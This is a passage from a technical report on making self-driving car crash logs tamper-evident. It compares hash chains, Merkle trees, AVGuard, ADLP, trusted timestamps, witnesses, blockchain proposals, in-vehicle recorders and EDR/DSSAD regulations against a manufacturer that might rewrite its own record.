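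The tree can also help detect selective disclosure. Each branch can carry a summary of the entries below it, such as their earliest and latest times, and the hashes cover the summaries too. An investigator can then ask for every entry between 9:19 and 9:58 p.m. and check that the company has not left out any that are in the log. The same method lets a company delete routine trips and prove that it kept everything it had agreed to keep. In one test, Crosby and Wallach deleted 98 percent of a log's entries this way.

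The overhead was modest even on a 2009-era computer. One processor core could add 1,750 entries a second, and signing took 83 percent of the work. The tree took up almost as much space as the log, 13.6 gigabytes for 14 gigabytes of entries. The entries were short text messages, so the tree would add proportionally far less to a log of camera images.

### AVGuard

Two research designs apply these ideas to self-driving cars. *AVGuard* (Hoque and Hasan) describes a system that collects entries from five parts of the driving software: sensors, perception, localisation, planning and control. It encrypts each entry with a law enforcement agency's public key, so only the agency can read it. This avoids the access problem in the Volvo engineers' recorder design. The system then adds the encrypted entry to a hash chain, and the manufacturer signs it. At the end of each day, the system publishes the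 hashes and signatures on the web.

Hoque and Hasan tested the perception part on a laptop, using 12,000 video frames from a public Waymo dataset. Their charts show that creating the proofs took less than 200 seconds and checking them took less than 7. They report that the design needs 32 bytes of storage per entry, or 384 kilobytes for the test, but this counts only the hash. Each entry also includes a signature, which takes another 256 bytes for the type they used, so the total is about 3.5 megabytes. That is still negligible compared with the 4,000 gigabytes of data they estimate a self-driving car produces in a day.

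AVGuard was also tested with a Bloom filter, a compact summary of a set that never rejects a true member but occasionally accepts a false one. The filter took up only 21 kilobytes for 12,000 entries at a false acceptance rate of 0.1 percent, but it was slower than the chain. At that rate, a forger who kept changing a trivial detail in a false entry would need about a thousand tries to find a version that passed. AVGuard therefore also checks the order of the entries with chained hashes.

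Hoque and Hasan's threat model covers every combination of honest and dishonest car owners, manufacturers and investigators, and they conclude that AVGuard can prevent all the collusion attacks they list. This is mostly right once the hashes are public, because anyone can compare a later version of the log with them. Until then, the manufacturer can alter the logs and rebuild the chain, because it holds the signing key. Hoque and Hasan list this attack, but their design assumes that the system can collect the logs and publish the proofs despite such attackers.

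The delay before publication leaves time to change a crash record. Uber's car hit Herzberg at 9:58 p.m., so publication at midnight would have left about two hours. A crash just after midnight would leave almost a full day. The design also transfers a trip's proofs to its main database when the car reaches its destination, so a car wrecked on the way would not trigger the transfer.

AVGuard records less detail than Uber's log did. Its perception entries list things such as cars, pedestrians, road signs and undefined objects, but not their positions or predicted paths. In Tempe, it might have shown an undefined object appearing and disappearing, but it would not have shown the paths the software predicted for Herzberg.

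### ADLP

A self-driving car's software components often come from different suppliers, and each supplier may want to blame another. *ADLP* (Yoon and Shao, 2019) gives the example of a camera component that sends a picture of a stop sign to a sign-recognition component. The car runs the stop sign. The camera's log contains the picture with the sign, but the recogniser's log contains a picture without one. If each component writes its own log, nobody can tell which entry is false.

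ADLP, the Accountable Data Logging Protocol, makes both sides sign for each delivery:

1. The sender attaches a signed hash of the data and a sequence number.
2. The receiver returns its own signed hash as a receipt.
3. Each side logs the exchange with both signatures.

If the recogniser logs a different picture, it can't produce the camera's signature for it. If it logs nothing, the receipt it sent is still in the camera's log. If it reuses an old signature, the sequence number is wrong. To enforce receipts, the sender withholds further data from any receiver that doesn't return one. This is risky in a moving car, because a fault in the receipts could cut the driving software off from its camera.

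Yoon and Shao prove that an honest component's entries will always pass as valid, whatever the other components do. If no components collude, the protocol exposes every dishonest one. Two components that collude can invent exchanges with each other or hide real ones, but they cannot do this with exchanges that involve an honest component. The proofs depend on a trusted logger that keeps the entries safe and on message software that will not send invalid signatures.

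A test of ADLP used a self-driving model car at one-tenth scale. Hashing and signing took about 3 milliseconds for a steering command and 3.5 for a camera image. Because the sender and receiver both sign, each message arrived about 6 or 7 milliseconds later than without ADLP. A car at 45 mph travels about 5 inches in that time, and the delays add up when data pass through several components. Processor use rose from 83 percent with ordinary logging to 89 percent with ADLP. The volume of logged data rose by only 1.1 percent, to about 37 megabytes a second, or about 134 gigabytes an hour, because a receiver can store the hash of an image instead of the image. The test used 1,024-bit keys, which are shorter than what is considered safe today, and signing with longer keys would take more time.

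The protocol would have been useful where Uber's system connected to other companies' components. For example, a signed exchange could have settled a dispute over what Velodyne's lidar unit had delivered to Uber's software. But Uber owned all the components that interpreted the scene and controlled the braking, which makes them a single group that could collude.

Even when components come from different suppliers, it matters who holds the keys. In the prototype, every component generated its own key on the same computer, and the operating system kept the keys apart. A company with full control of that computer could read all the keys and sign as any component.

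### Entries that never reach the log

A log can lack entries because its designers left gaps, as in Ford's Mach-E, or because the recorder can't write entries fast enough. When Zhao and colleagues tested logging systems under heavy load, existing systems lost between 31 and 98 percent of their entries, while the team's own system lost almost none. A car's computers may be under their heaviest load in the seconds before a crash.

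A sudden failure can also destroy entries that the recorder had confirmed as saved. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a hash-chained log for a service that approves or refuses the actions of AI agents. In one set-up, the database confirmed each entry before writing it to disk. Shaw crashed the database in five runs, and the log lost seven decisions that users had already received. Every chain still passed its check. Shaw found the losses only because the test program had kept its own list of the answers.

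Shaw's remedy is to write each entry to disk before giving an answer, and to give no answer if the write fails. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, no answer lacked an entry. Writing the entry took about 45 percent of the server's time per decision. The rule works for decisions that can wait, such as refunds, but a car must brake even if its disk is full. A vehicle recorder may therefore lose some entries, and investigators need another source to find out which ones.

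A log entry also doesn't prove that the recorded decision had any effect. Shaw's log contained 287 decisions that never reached the user. Similarly, a logged brake command doesn't prove that the brakes were applied.

### Which attacks each design detects

In the table, the rows for edits, deletions and truncation apply to someone who can change the file but has none of the keys. The row for a full rewrite applies to a record holder that has every key, including any the recorder was supposed to erase. False input means a sensor or program supplied wrong data and the recorder stored it unchanged.

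| Attack | Signed hash chain | Erased keys | Merkle tree with outside auditors | AVGuard | ADLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion from the middle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the other component's entry survives |
| Truncation | No | Only with a running code or a known length | Yes, for entries covered by a hash that an auditor holds | Only after publication | Only if the other component's entries survive |
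| Full rewrite | No | No | Yes, for entries covered by a hash that an auditor holds | Only after publication | No |
| False input | No | No | No | No | No, but it shows which component sent the data |
| Entry never written | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the other component logged the exchange |

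## Timestamps and copies held by outsiders

In the toy log, a company with the signing key could replace the final hash 498 with 405 because nobody else had seen 498. Anchoring guards against this by having the company deposit the log's latest hash with outsiders, who can produce it later. The protection depends on how soon the outsiders receive the hash and whether the company can influence them.

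### Vehicle time and trusted timestamps

Every entry in a vehicle log carries a time from the vehicle's own clock. The company sets that clock and writes the software that copies its reading into the log, so it can write an entry at midnight and timestamp it 9:58 p.m.

A trusted timestamp comes from an outside service, which receives a hash, adds the time from its own clock and signs the two together. The company can't get a 9:58 timestamp at midnight unless the service cooperates or somebody steals the service's key. If a log puts a detection at 9:58:40 and the trusted timestamp is 10:05:00, the company had more than six minutes to write or change that entry.

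### Linked timestamps

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with a "digital safety-deposit box", in which a client sends a document to a service that records the time and keeps a copy. But the service can read the document, long files are expensive to send and store, and the copy may get lost or damaged. Sending only a hash solves the privacy and size problems, and the service needs no archive if the client keeps a signed certificate. A dishonest service could still sign a false date for a client.

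Their remedy was to link the certificates. For each request, the service signs:

- the request's number and time
- the client's identity and hash
- the time, identity and hash from the previous request, plus a hash of that request's own linking information.

The service then gives the client the identity of whoever made the next request. Anyone who doubts a certificate can contact that next client, whose certificate should contain the disputed hash. They can continue checking along the chain in either direction. To insert a backdated certificate, the service would have to change certificates that other clients already hold. Haber and Stornetta thought the only way to cheat was to build a false chain so long that the investigator would give up checking it.

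In *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*, Just showed an easier way. The service attaches the backdated certificate to an old one, which creates a branch, and then adds genuine new requests after it. An investigator who follows the branch forward meets only real clients. Following it backward should expose the fraud, because the old certificate's owner knows who came next, unless the cheating client itself came next and the names match. According to Just, a client can arrange this by regularly timestamping meaningless documents. A car company that timestamped its logs every minute would have many suitable places in the chain to attach a backdated certificate, even if it had never planned any fraud.

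Publishing the hashes closes this loophole. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) proposed combining many requests in a hash tree and printing the top hash in a newspaper every day. A certificate on a branch created later would not lead to the hash printed on its supposed date, and libraries would hold copies of that newspaper.

### The RFC 3161 protocol

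Most timestamp services today follow RFC 3161, an internet standard that Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set out in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. It doesn't require linking and relies on a trusted authority instead:

1. The company sends a hash, the name of the hash function and, if it wishes, a large random number that it uses only once.
2. The authority signs a token that contains the hash, the time, a serial number, the policy it follows and any random number it received.
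3. The company checks the signature and the hash. It also checks the time or the random number, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
4. Later, an investigator hashes the log, compares the result with the hash in the token, and checks the authority's signature and certificate.

The timestamping authority must not examine the hash beyond checking its length, and the token must not identify the requester, so the log itself must show which car it came from. The standard also lets an organisation run an authority for its own purposes, so a record holder could present compliant tokens issued by its own server. An investigator needs to know who controlled the authority's key as well as whether the signature is valid.

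Timestamps are also too coarse to reconstruct a crash. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better. With one-second accuracy, the order of two tokens is certain only if their times differ by more than two seconds, unless the authority guarantees the order of its tokens. Uber's software relabelled Herzberg several times in 5.6 seconds. A hash chain could establish the order of those labels, and a timestamp on its final hash could show that the whole sequence existed by a certain time.

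If somebody steals an authority's key, all its tokens become doubtful, including the genuine ones. Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities or keeping an audit trail of every token. Old cryptography can also become breakable, which matters when a case lasts for years, as Vasquez's did. The owner can renew a timestamp by getting a new one before the old method fails. Bayer and colleagues corrected the earlier advice by saying that the new timestamp must cover both the document and the old certificate. Otherwise, someone who learns to construct a second document with the same old hash could claim the certificate for it.

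### What a timestamp proves

A trusted timestamp proves that a record existed by a given time, assuming that the hash function is sound and the service is honest. It sets a latest possible time for the record's creation, but not an earliest one. Bayer and colleagues explain that proving a document was created after a given moment requires including something in it that nobody could have predicted before then. A regulator could send each car a new random number every minute to include in its log. An entry that followed the number in the hash chain would have to be newer than the number and older than the next deposit. This would show when the car wrote the entry, but not when the event happened.

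A timestamp also does not show that the recorded data is accurate or that the log is complete. IETF's *TrackOne VTL* (2026), a draft specification for records of sensor measurements, states both limits.

The company may also have made another version of the log. An authority that doesn't examine what it signs will timestamp both a log that records a speed of 43 mph and one that records 40. A company could get genuine tokens for both soon after a crash, wait to see what the bystanders' videos show, and hand over whichever log suits it.

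Haber and Stornetta argued that routine timestamping protects documents that nobody yet has a reason to change, which they called "tamper-unpredictable". Logs of ordinary trips fit this description, even those later found to show a fault the company had ignored. The log of a fatal crash does not, because the company may learn of the crash within minutes.

### The time left for rewriting

Suppose a car deposits its latest hash every T seconds and each deposit takes d seconds to arrive. An entry that the car writes s seconds after one deposit must wait T − s seconds for the next. The company can therefore change it for

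T − s + d

seconds. The longest window is T + d, for an entry just after a deposit, and the average is T/2 + d. Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a draft standard for logs that companies keep themselves, gives the same upper limit.

The table assumes a two-second delay, a car that runs all day, and 965 bytes per deposit. The deposit size is the minimum for a signed batch in *Black Block Recorder* (White, Caiazza and colleagues, 2019), a robot logging design assessed below.

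| Deposit interval | Longest window | Average window | Data sent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 24 hours | 12 hours | 965 bytes |
| One minute | 62 seconds | 32 seconds | 1.4 megabytes |
| One second | 3 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 83 megabytes |

A daily deposit, like AVGuard's, can leave executives and engineers time to meet and decide what to change. One-minute deposits leave time for little except a pre-programmed edit. With one-second deposits, outsiders receive much of the evidence before there is a crash to hide. In Tempe, they would have received a hash covering the first radar detection at least 2.6 seconds before impact. The entry in which the software recognised the emergency could have remained open to editing until 1.8 seconds after impact.

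By 1994, the developers of a timestamp service were already planning to close their hash trees more than once a minute, according to a message that May (1994) posted to a mailing list.

A car can send a hash of its data long before it can send the data itself. Cruise's 45-second video was not ready on its servers until almost five hours after the crash, but the car could have sent a 32-byte hash of the same footage within seconds. Investigators could then have checked the video against that hash to see whether the file had changed in between.

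All of this depends on a working connection. If a collision breaks the antenna or cuts the power, d becomes the time until the data reach an outsider by some other route. A car that reconnects after six hours leaves a six-hour window, even if it normally makes a deposit every second. According to Mih, entries after the last deposit that a witness received are no better protected than those in a log with no witness. If deposits had relied on the Ford data stream, which stopped before the San Antonio crash, they would not have covered any of the crash.

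If the company has declared in advance how often it will make deposits, as Mih requires, outsiders will at least notice a missing one. They can't tell from the gap whether the crash destroyed the antenna or the company programmed the car to stop sending after an impact. Investigators might be able to tell from the physical damage and the mobile network's records. They can also copy and hash the car's storage themselves as soon as they seize it, which ends the period in which the data could be changed undetected.

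### Different logs for different people

In the Merkle tree example, a company that showed the police a top hash of 186 and a regulator a top hash of 93 could avoid detection only until the police and the regulator compared the two hashes. With a witness, this comparison happens routinely.

A witness is an outside party that remembers the last signed log head (the top hash and the number of entries) it accepted from each log. When the log grows, the company sends the new head with a proof that the new log still contains the old one. The witness adds its own signature only if the proof is correct, according to *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, transparency.dev's introduction to the method. A witness that has accepted 186 for the four-entry log will therefore refuse 93, whereas an ordinary timestamp authority would sign both.

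The company could still send 186 to one witness and 93 to another. Both heads correctly extend the two-entry log that ended in 412, so both witnesses would sign. Investigators can prevent this by requiring signatures from several witnesses. If there are n witnesses and a valid head needs q signatures, two conflicting heads need 2q signatures in total. An honest witness signs only one of them, so at least 2q − n witnesses would have to sign both. With five witnesses and three required signatures, the company needs one dishonest witness. With four required signatures, it needs three. If only two signatures are required, it can get both heads signed without any dishonest witnesses.

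Once the two logs diverge, no later entry can reconcile them, so the company has to prevent readers of one log from comparing it with the other indefinitely. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft design for public logs of messaging keys, calls such a split "permanent and easily detectable", but it is easy to detect only if the recipients compare log heads or rely on some of the same witnesses.

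*tlog witness*, a specification for this exchange, requires a witness to remember only the latest head. Mih advises keeping every head, which suits crash investigations better because the investigator will want the one from the night of the crash. Mih also points out that a witness can't rule out that a company has a second log under another name. A regulator could reduce that risk by registering one log for each car.

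A server that the record holder runs doesn't count as a witness, and independent witnesses are still scarce. transparency.dev reported that custodians were running 15 dedicated witness devices, but one team was responsible for the whole network. An earlier network from the same team monitored logs for software and firmware, not crash records.

### Blockchain proposals for vehicle records

A blockchain is a hash-linked ledger that many computers copy and extend under an agreed rule. Only approved members can add to a permissioned blockchain. *Block4Forensic* (Cebe, Erdin and colleagues, 2018) proposes a permissioned ledger for evidence from connected cars. *Blockchain-inspired Event Recording System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Meamari and Shen, 2018) proposes Proof of Event, a scheme in which nearby cars record and confirm a crash. Black Block Recorder protects the logs of robots, including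 self-driving cars. *A Distributed 'Black Box' Audit Trail Design Specification* (Falco and Siegel, 2020) uses a public blockchain to track the software in a car.

| Proposal | What the ledger stores | Who runs the nodes | What the researchers measured | What the manufacturer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block4Forensic | Hashes of EDR data, messages received from nearby cars, diagnostic reports and maintenance records | Manufacturers, insurers and maintenance centres; police keep a copy | Nothing | Its copy of the diagnostic reports |
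| Proof of Event | Data and hashes from the crashed cars and nearby cars | Cars in the area; the DMV keeps the finished block | Nothing | The software in its cars, including whether they report a crash |
| Black Block Recorder | 36-byte checkpoints, each with a hash and an entry number | Approved members, including manufacturers | Lost messages, processor load and message sizes | The full log, and the recorder unless an independent party runs it |
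| Falco and Siegel | Hashes of software versions and settings | Ethereum's public network; a manufacturer, fleet manager or agency runs the node that receives the car's reports | Nothing | The receiving node, if it runs it |

In Block4Forensic, a randomly chosen member proposes each block and the others vote on it. The voting is reliable only if more than two thirds of the members are honest. One manufacturer could not rewrite an accepted hash alone, but it could have many votes if its own dealerships counted as maintenance centres. The police, who have less at stake than the companies, have no vote. Members also check that an entry's time falls within the five-minute life of the car's certificate, so a time that is wrong by a few minutes could pass. Cebe and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the design keeps the underlying data available. If a manufacturer deleted a diagnostic report,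 the hash would show that the report had existed, but nobody could read it.

Block4Forensic also saves the safety messages that a car receives from its neighbours around a crash. In Proof of Event, the crashed car requests evidence by short-range radio, and cars within range respond with their own positions, times and sensor records. Other cars in the same mobile phone cell check the data against their hashes, and when enough of them have signed, one sends the block to the DMV. Guo and colleagues give the example of a car that reports its speed as 20 mph while three neighbours report a higher speed for it. Such a mismatch could expose a false log even if the company wrote it before the first deposit.

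However, the cars that sign check only that the data match the hashes, not that the data are true. On an empty road, there may be no other cars to respond, which leaves only the crashed car's own recorder. In a city where one robotaxi company owns most of the equipped cars, that company's software could be both witness and verifier. After a collision with a pedestrian, the record also depends on the company's car sending the request.

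Black Block Recorder is the only one of the four with test results. On a laptop, it lost messages at about the same rate as the standard recorder for the same robot software. White and colleagues also estimated the network use of a small robot that records 20 data streams at 1.4 megabytes a second. One checkpoint per stream per second would need about 110 kilobits a second, or 1 percent of the recorded volume. Network use depends on the number of streams and checkpoints, so large camera files would not increase it. These figures don't show how a network of nodes would perform with a whole fleet.

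The recorder runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor, and both it and the robot must sign each batch of checkpoints. The second signature prevents the manufacturer from adding false checkpoints alone, but only if an independent company controls the enclave. The recorder can continue from its last hash after a power cut, which is useful in a crash, but it can't recover entries it never saved.

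Falco and Siegel's system does not cover crash data, although they suggest that later versions might. It could still help an investigator who needed to know exactly which software a car had been using in order to rerun its sensor data. Once a hash is on Ethereum, a manufacturer has no practical way to rewrite it. But a manufacturer that runs the receiving node could delay or drop a report before it reaches the blockchain.

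### Whether a plain server would do as well

Outsiders need only receive the hash of a car's log promptly, keep it and produce it later, which a regulator's server or an ordinary timestamp service can do. Bitcoin needs a shared ledger because many strangers write to it and one of them might spend the same coin twice, but a car's log has only one writer. If 10,000 cars each sent a 32-byte hash every minute, the server would receive about 167 hashes a second and store 461 megabytes a day. It would also record the time more reliably than a blockchain, which White and colleagues note preserves the order of events but does not guarantee accurate times.

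The main objection to relying on a regulator to hold the hashes is that it makes one organisation a single point of failure. The regulator might lose the hashes, suffer a break-in or favour a company whose testing it had approved. A ledger with many independent nodes would survive any of these. But a company could instead send each hash to a regulator, a commercial timestamp authority and an insurer. The company would then need help from all three to rewrite the log unnoticed, and the three would not have to agree on a shared ledger or communicate until an investigation began. Witnesses can add protection against conflicting versions of the log without a blockchain. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, describes how to add such a log to an ordinary server with public tools.

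The case for a blockchain is weak for a single company's crash logs. A ledger that manufacturers run together may protect investigators less than a server run by one honest regulator. A public blockchain could still be useful as an extra place to deposit hashes, especially if the parties can't agree on a trusted authority.

None of these systems can restore a missing file from its hash. An outsider can replace the file only if it holds a full copy, as in Haber and Stornetta's safety-deposit box. Copying everything a self-driving car records would be impractical, but an outsider could feasibly keep a few minutes of recordings from around each crash. NHTSA found the dragging in the Cruise case because it had the full video. If the car had also deposited a hash at the time of the crash, NHTSA could have confirmed that the video matched the car's original recording.

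## Recorders in the vehicle and the rules for protecting them

A deposited hash protects only the data the car's recorder used to compute it. If the recorder's software changes a speed from 43 to 40 before computing the hash, the altered record will match every outside copy of that hash. Some protection therefore has to start inside the vehicle, before the recorder computes the first hash.

### Memory that locks after a crash

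Part 563, the US rule on EDRs (reproduced on the website CustomsMobile), requires an EDR to lock its memory after a crash that fires the airbags, so that nothing overwrites the data. The UN's equivalent, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), also requires a lock when a system that protects pedestrians fires, such as a pop-up bonnet. Its lock guards against overwriting "by subsequent event", such as a second collision. Neither rule mentions deliberate changes to the data.

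If the lock is only an instruction in the airbag controller's software, new software can remove it. Write-once memory is harder to defeat because writing to it physically alters the chip, for example by burning out tiny fuses. A company that has the car could still replace the chip with one that holds different values. Write-once memory also doesn't prevent a false value from being recorded in the first place.

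According to *WIP* (Setiadji, Anthi and colleagues, 2025), a work-in-progress paper on a prototype recorder, Ryo Kurachi and colleagues tested event data recorders (EDRs) and showed that an attacker could alter or overwrite the data, or plant false values by sending fake messages over the car's internal network. A lock would not stop the fake messages, because they arrive before the recorder saves anything.

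### Chips that keep the signing key

A secure chip can hold a signing key without releasing it. The recorder passes a hash to the chip, which returns a signature. Nobody has a copy of the key if the chip generated it, but a manufacturer that loaded the key in the factory may have kept one.

But a company doesn't need a copy if its software can get signatures from the chip. In the toy log, it could change the 43 to 40 and have the chip sign the new hashes, 848 and 405. A counter that can only go up would expose this. Suppose the chip numbered the four original signatures 1 to 4. The two new signatures would be numbers 5 and 6, so the rewritten log would run 1, 2, 5, 6. The counter would also reveal entries deleted from the end of the log, because the chip's count would be higher than the last number in the log.

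This protection fails if the company can reset the counter, load its own program onto the chip or fit a new chip. A regulator could register each chip's public key before the car goes on the road, so that a replacement chip could be detected. Someone other than the manufacturer would also need to control the chip's program.

### Sensors that sign their output

A sensor could sign its data before the driving software receives it. If Velodyne's lidar unit in Tempe had numbered each scan and signed it with a key that Uber could not use, Uber could not have altered or dropped a scan without leaving a trace.

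The signatures would have let independent engineers confirm that the scans were unaltered, which would have made a rerun of the sensor data through Uber's software more convincing. They would not have covered the labels that Uber's software gave Herzberg.

Sensor signing is much weaker when the company under investigation builds its own sensors, because it controls their signing keys too. A company could also point a genuine sensor at a false scene, though staging a crash for all of a car's sensors at once would be very difficult.

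### Checks on the running software

With secure boot, a car's computer checks each program's signature before running it. Strandberg and colleagues list secure boot among their requirements so that an intruder can't quietly replace the recorder's software. But the manufacturer signs that software, so it could sign a version that skips certain entries, and secure boot would accept it.

In a stronger method called remote attestation, a secure chip computes a hash of the running software and signs it. An outsider then compares that hash with the hash of a version that a regulator has approved. This reveals an unapproved update unless the manufacturer controls the chip. But the approved version could itself contain a setting that reduces logging after an impact, which the comparison wouldn't detect. Only someone who examined or tested the code would find it.

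Software updates are also a risk after a crash. A car that is still connected could receive one before investigators arrive to disconnect it, which may take hours, so the recorder would need to block updates automatically after an impact.

### A storage design from 2020

Vinzenz and Eggendorfer (2020), in *Proposal for a Secure Forensic Data Storage*, tried to protect crash data without adding any hardware. Vinzenz works on security at ZF, a large supplier of car parts. Their design uses the telematics unit, the computer that connects a car to the mobile network:

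1. The unit collects selected data for a set period, such as one second, and compresses them into a block. The data can include the car's position, messages from its control units and nearby phones.
2. It adds the previous block's authentication tag, a short code that serves the same purpose as a hash in a chain.
3. It creates a one-time key pair, combines it with the manufacturer's public key to encrypt the block, and erases the private half of the pair.
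4. It writes the block to a circular buffer, where new blocks eventually overwrite the oldest.
5. An investigator with a court order later obtains the manufacturer's private key and decrypts the blocks.

About 520 megabytes would hold a month of driving at 200 bytes a second. A buffer of similar size would hold little more than an hour with the largest permitted blocks. A sudden loss of power could destroy the last second of data. In Tempe, that second included the alert to the operator, Vasquez, and her taking the steering wheel.

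Vinzenz and Eggendorfer measured only speed. On a 1.2-gigahertz processor, compressing and encrypting a 100-kilobyte block took about 201 milliseconds, and creating the shared key took 2 milliseconds. Writing one such block every second would therefore use about a fifth of that processor's time.

The design encrypts data with a public key, which keeps the data private but doesn't prove who created them. Vinzenz and Eggendorfer write that disputing the data's origin would be infeasible, yet they acknowledge that an attacker with full control of the unit could use the public key to forge blocks. To prove origin, the unit would also need to sign each block with its own private key.

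This design gives the manufacturer more power to falsify the log than an outsider who broke into the unit would have. The outsider could invent new data but could not make a small edit to the old data, because changing one block changes its tag, which the next block contains in encrypted form. The outsider would have to replace that block and every later one without being able to read them. The manufacturer holds the private key, so it could decrypt the whole log, change a single recorded speed and encrypt everything again.

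Vinzenz and Eggendorfer consider misuse by company employees and recommend restricted accounts and hardware isolation. They also suggest uploading the tags to a server run by the manufacturer, so that later changes would be detectable.

### The 2025 black box prototype

Setiadji and colleagues focused on two other weaknesses, unreliable clocks and impostor control units. They built their recorder for less than £120 from a GPS receiver and a Raspberry Pi 5, a small general-purpose computer. It connects to a car's CAN bus, the network that carries messages between control units, and adds the GPS time, its own clock's time and the car's position to each message.

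The recorder also queries the control units. In the tests, three Arduino hobby boards simulated the engine, brake and airbag units. The recorder requested access to each unit, received a number called a seed, and returned a key computed from it. The unit then granted access and reported its software version, for example "v1.2".

This exchange is weaker than it appears because it authenticates the recorder to the control unit but not the control unit to the recorder. In one test, a fake control unit sent a seed, accepted the recorder's answer and gave its version as "0000". Only the wrong version number exposed the fake, so it could have escaped detection by replying "v1.2". A manufacturer that had altered the brake software could do the same, because the software reports its own version number. A hash of the software computed by a separate secure chip would be much better evidence.

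The recorder's speed tests had mixed results:

| Messages per second | Runs | Messages lost per run | Unexplained messages per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Not stated | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 9 | 0 to 20 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 5 | 4 to 520 | 1 to 8 |

Setiadji and colleagues call the recorder's performance robust up to 2,000 messages a second, although it lost messages in seven of the nine runs at that rate. The losses were small, and their simulated vehicle, which took its data from a truck-driving video game, produced only about 500 messages a second. The unexplained messages are more worrying for an investigator than the gaps left by lost ones, because a spurious message could look like a real command.

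Nobody has yet tested the prototype in a real car. Setiadji and colleagues leave the stored log's security and crash resistance to future work, so their black box does not yet protect the record from someone who can open the file. Its main advantage for crash investigations is that it works separately from the car's own systems. A box owned by an insurer or regulator could provide a second record of braking and steering messages. It would show how an ADS had classified a pedestrian only if the software sent that information over the same network.

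### Clocks that disagree

A modern car can have about 150 control units, according to Strandberg and colleagues. CAN messages carry no timestamps, so each recorder adds a time from whichever clock it uses. A quartz clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains about 1.7 seconds a day, so two unsynchronised units can soon disagree by more than the length of the events that matter in a crash.

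In Tempe, Vasquez took the steering wheel 0.18 seconds after the alert. Suppose one recorder had logged the alert and another had logged the steering, and the second recorder's clock was 0.3 seconds slow. The combined timeline would show her taking the wheel 0.12 seconds before the alert. An investigator could wrongly conclude that she had noticed the danger before the car warned her.

Investigators can correct such errors by lining up the two records at an event that appears in both, such as the impact. With two shared events some time apart, they can also work out whether one clock ran faster. The precision depends on how often each recorder takes a reading. With two readings a second, an event could have happened up to half a second before the reading that first shows it.

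EDR timing is also imprecise. Under Part 563, a reading labeled as one second before the crash may come from any time between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself. An EDR that met this standard could not have shown whether the alert or the steering came first in Tempe.

GPS gives separate recorders a common time, but the receiver can lose its signal in a tunnel, and someone with a transmitter can imitate the satellites. Setiadji and colleagues therefore also log a second clock. Their published examples show GPS time only to the nearest second. Four messages from a simulated attack are all stamped 15:29:57, and at 500 messages a second, hundreds would share each timestamp. The order of the entries shows which message the recorder received first, but an investigator could not match the messages to another recorder's log to within a tenth of a second.

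Poor synchronisation also makes tampering easier to explain away. If two untampered clocks can differ by a second, a company can blame the clocks when its log puts the braking half a second earlier than another record does. It couldn't do so if the clocks agreed to within a few milliseconds.

### What the recorder rules require

EDR rules cover the car's motion and safety equipment. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) logs when the automation was on, off or overridden. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group* (2022), the UN working group on these recorders described the DSSAD's main purposes as monitoring safety and identifying when the automated system was in control. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a DSSAD.

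| | US Part 563 | UN Regulation 160 | UN Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder | EDR | EDR | DSSAD |
| Main contents | Speed, accelerator, brakes, seat belts, airbags and the change in speed during the crash | Similar data, plus steering and the status of driver-assistance features | Automation switched on, off or overridden; requests to take over; emergency manoeuvres; collisions; serious failures |
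| Period covered | 5 seconds before the crash, rising to 20 | 5 seconds before the crash | Separate events, each with a date and time |
| Wording on manipulation | None; memory locks after an airbag fires | None; memory locks after certain crashes, and nobody may be able to switch the EDR off | "adequate protection against manipulation (e.g. data erasure) of stored data" |
| Who can read the data | People with legal access and a tool that the manufacturer must make commercially available | Left to national or regional law | Left to national or regional law, but the data must be readable through a standard port |
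| Explicit protection against the manufacturer | No | No | No |

Of the three rules, only Regulation 157 addresses deliberate tampering, but it does not define "adequate" or specify whose tampering must be prevented. A recorder could comply by keeping out thieves and drivers, even if the manufacturer held every key. The regulation also requires timestamps to be accurate only to within one second. In Tempe, a DSSAD would have shown that the automation was on until just before the impact, but not why the car failed to brake.

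Part 563 gives outsiders more practical help. The manufacturer must ensure that a tool for reading the EDR is on the market within 90 days of the model's first sale. The EDR must also report how many times it had been powered up by the crash and by the download. If the counts are 5,000 and 5,003, somebody switched the system on three times in between. Comparing the counts could therefore alert an investigator to undocumented use of the car.

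NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) sets the timetable for the longer recordings. Most manufacturers must record 20 seconds of data, at ten readings a second, in 25 percent of their EDR-equipped vehicles from September 2028 and in all of them from September 2031. Each recording will then hold about 200 speed readings instead of 10. NHTSA had earlier estimated the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle. Car makers said some models would need more memory, and more reserve power to finish saving the data after a crash cut the main supply. The rule still doesn't require any vehicle to have an EDR, and NHTSA delayed the new requirements partly because manufacturers might otherwise disable theirs.

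During that rulemaking, a group from the engineering association IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt a standard that locks EDR data with encrypted digital keys. The group worried that strangers could use a car's diagnostic port to delete or copy the data. NHTSA declined because the request was outside the scope of its proposal. The lock would have helped against strangers, but the group's argument did not address a manufacturer that wanted to change its own record.

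Under US law, EDR data belongs to the vehicle's owner or lessee, with exceptions that include some safety research. This protects the driver's privacy in a private car, but the owner of a robotaxi may be the company under investigation.

China's mandatory standard for data storage systems for automated driving (DSSADs), GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026. On June 24, 2026, the UN adopted its first regulation for fully driverless vehicles, UN Regulation 185 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It covers cars, buses and goods vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) and requires a DSSAD that makes safety-relevant data "available for oversight" (UN News, 2026).

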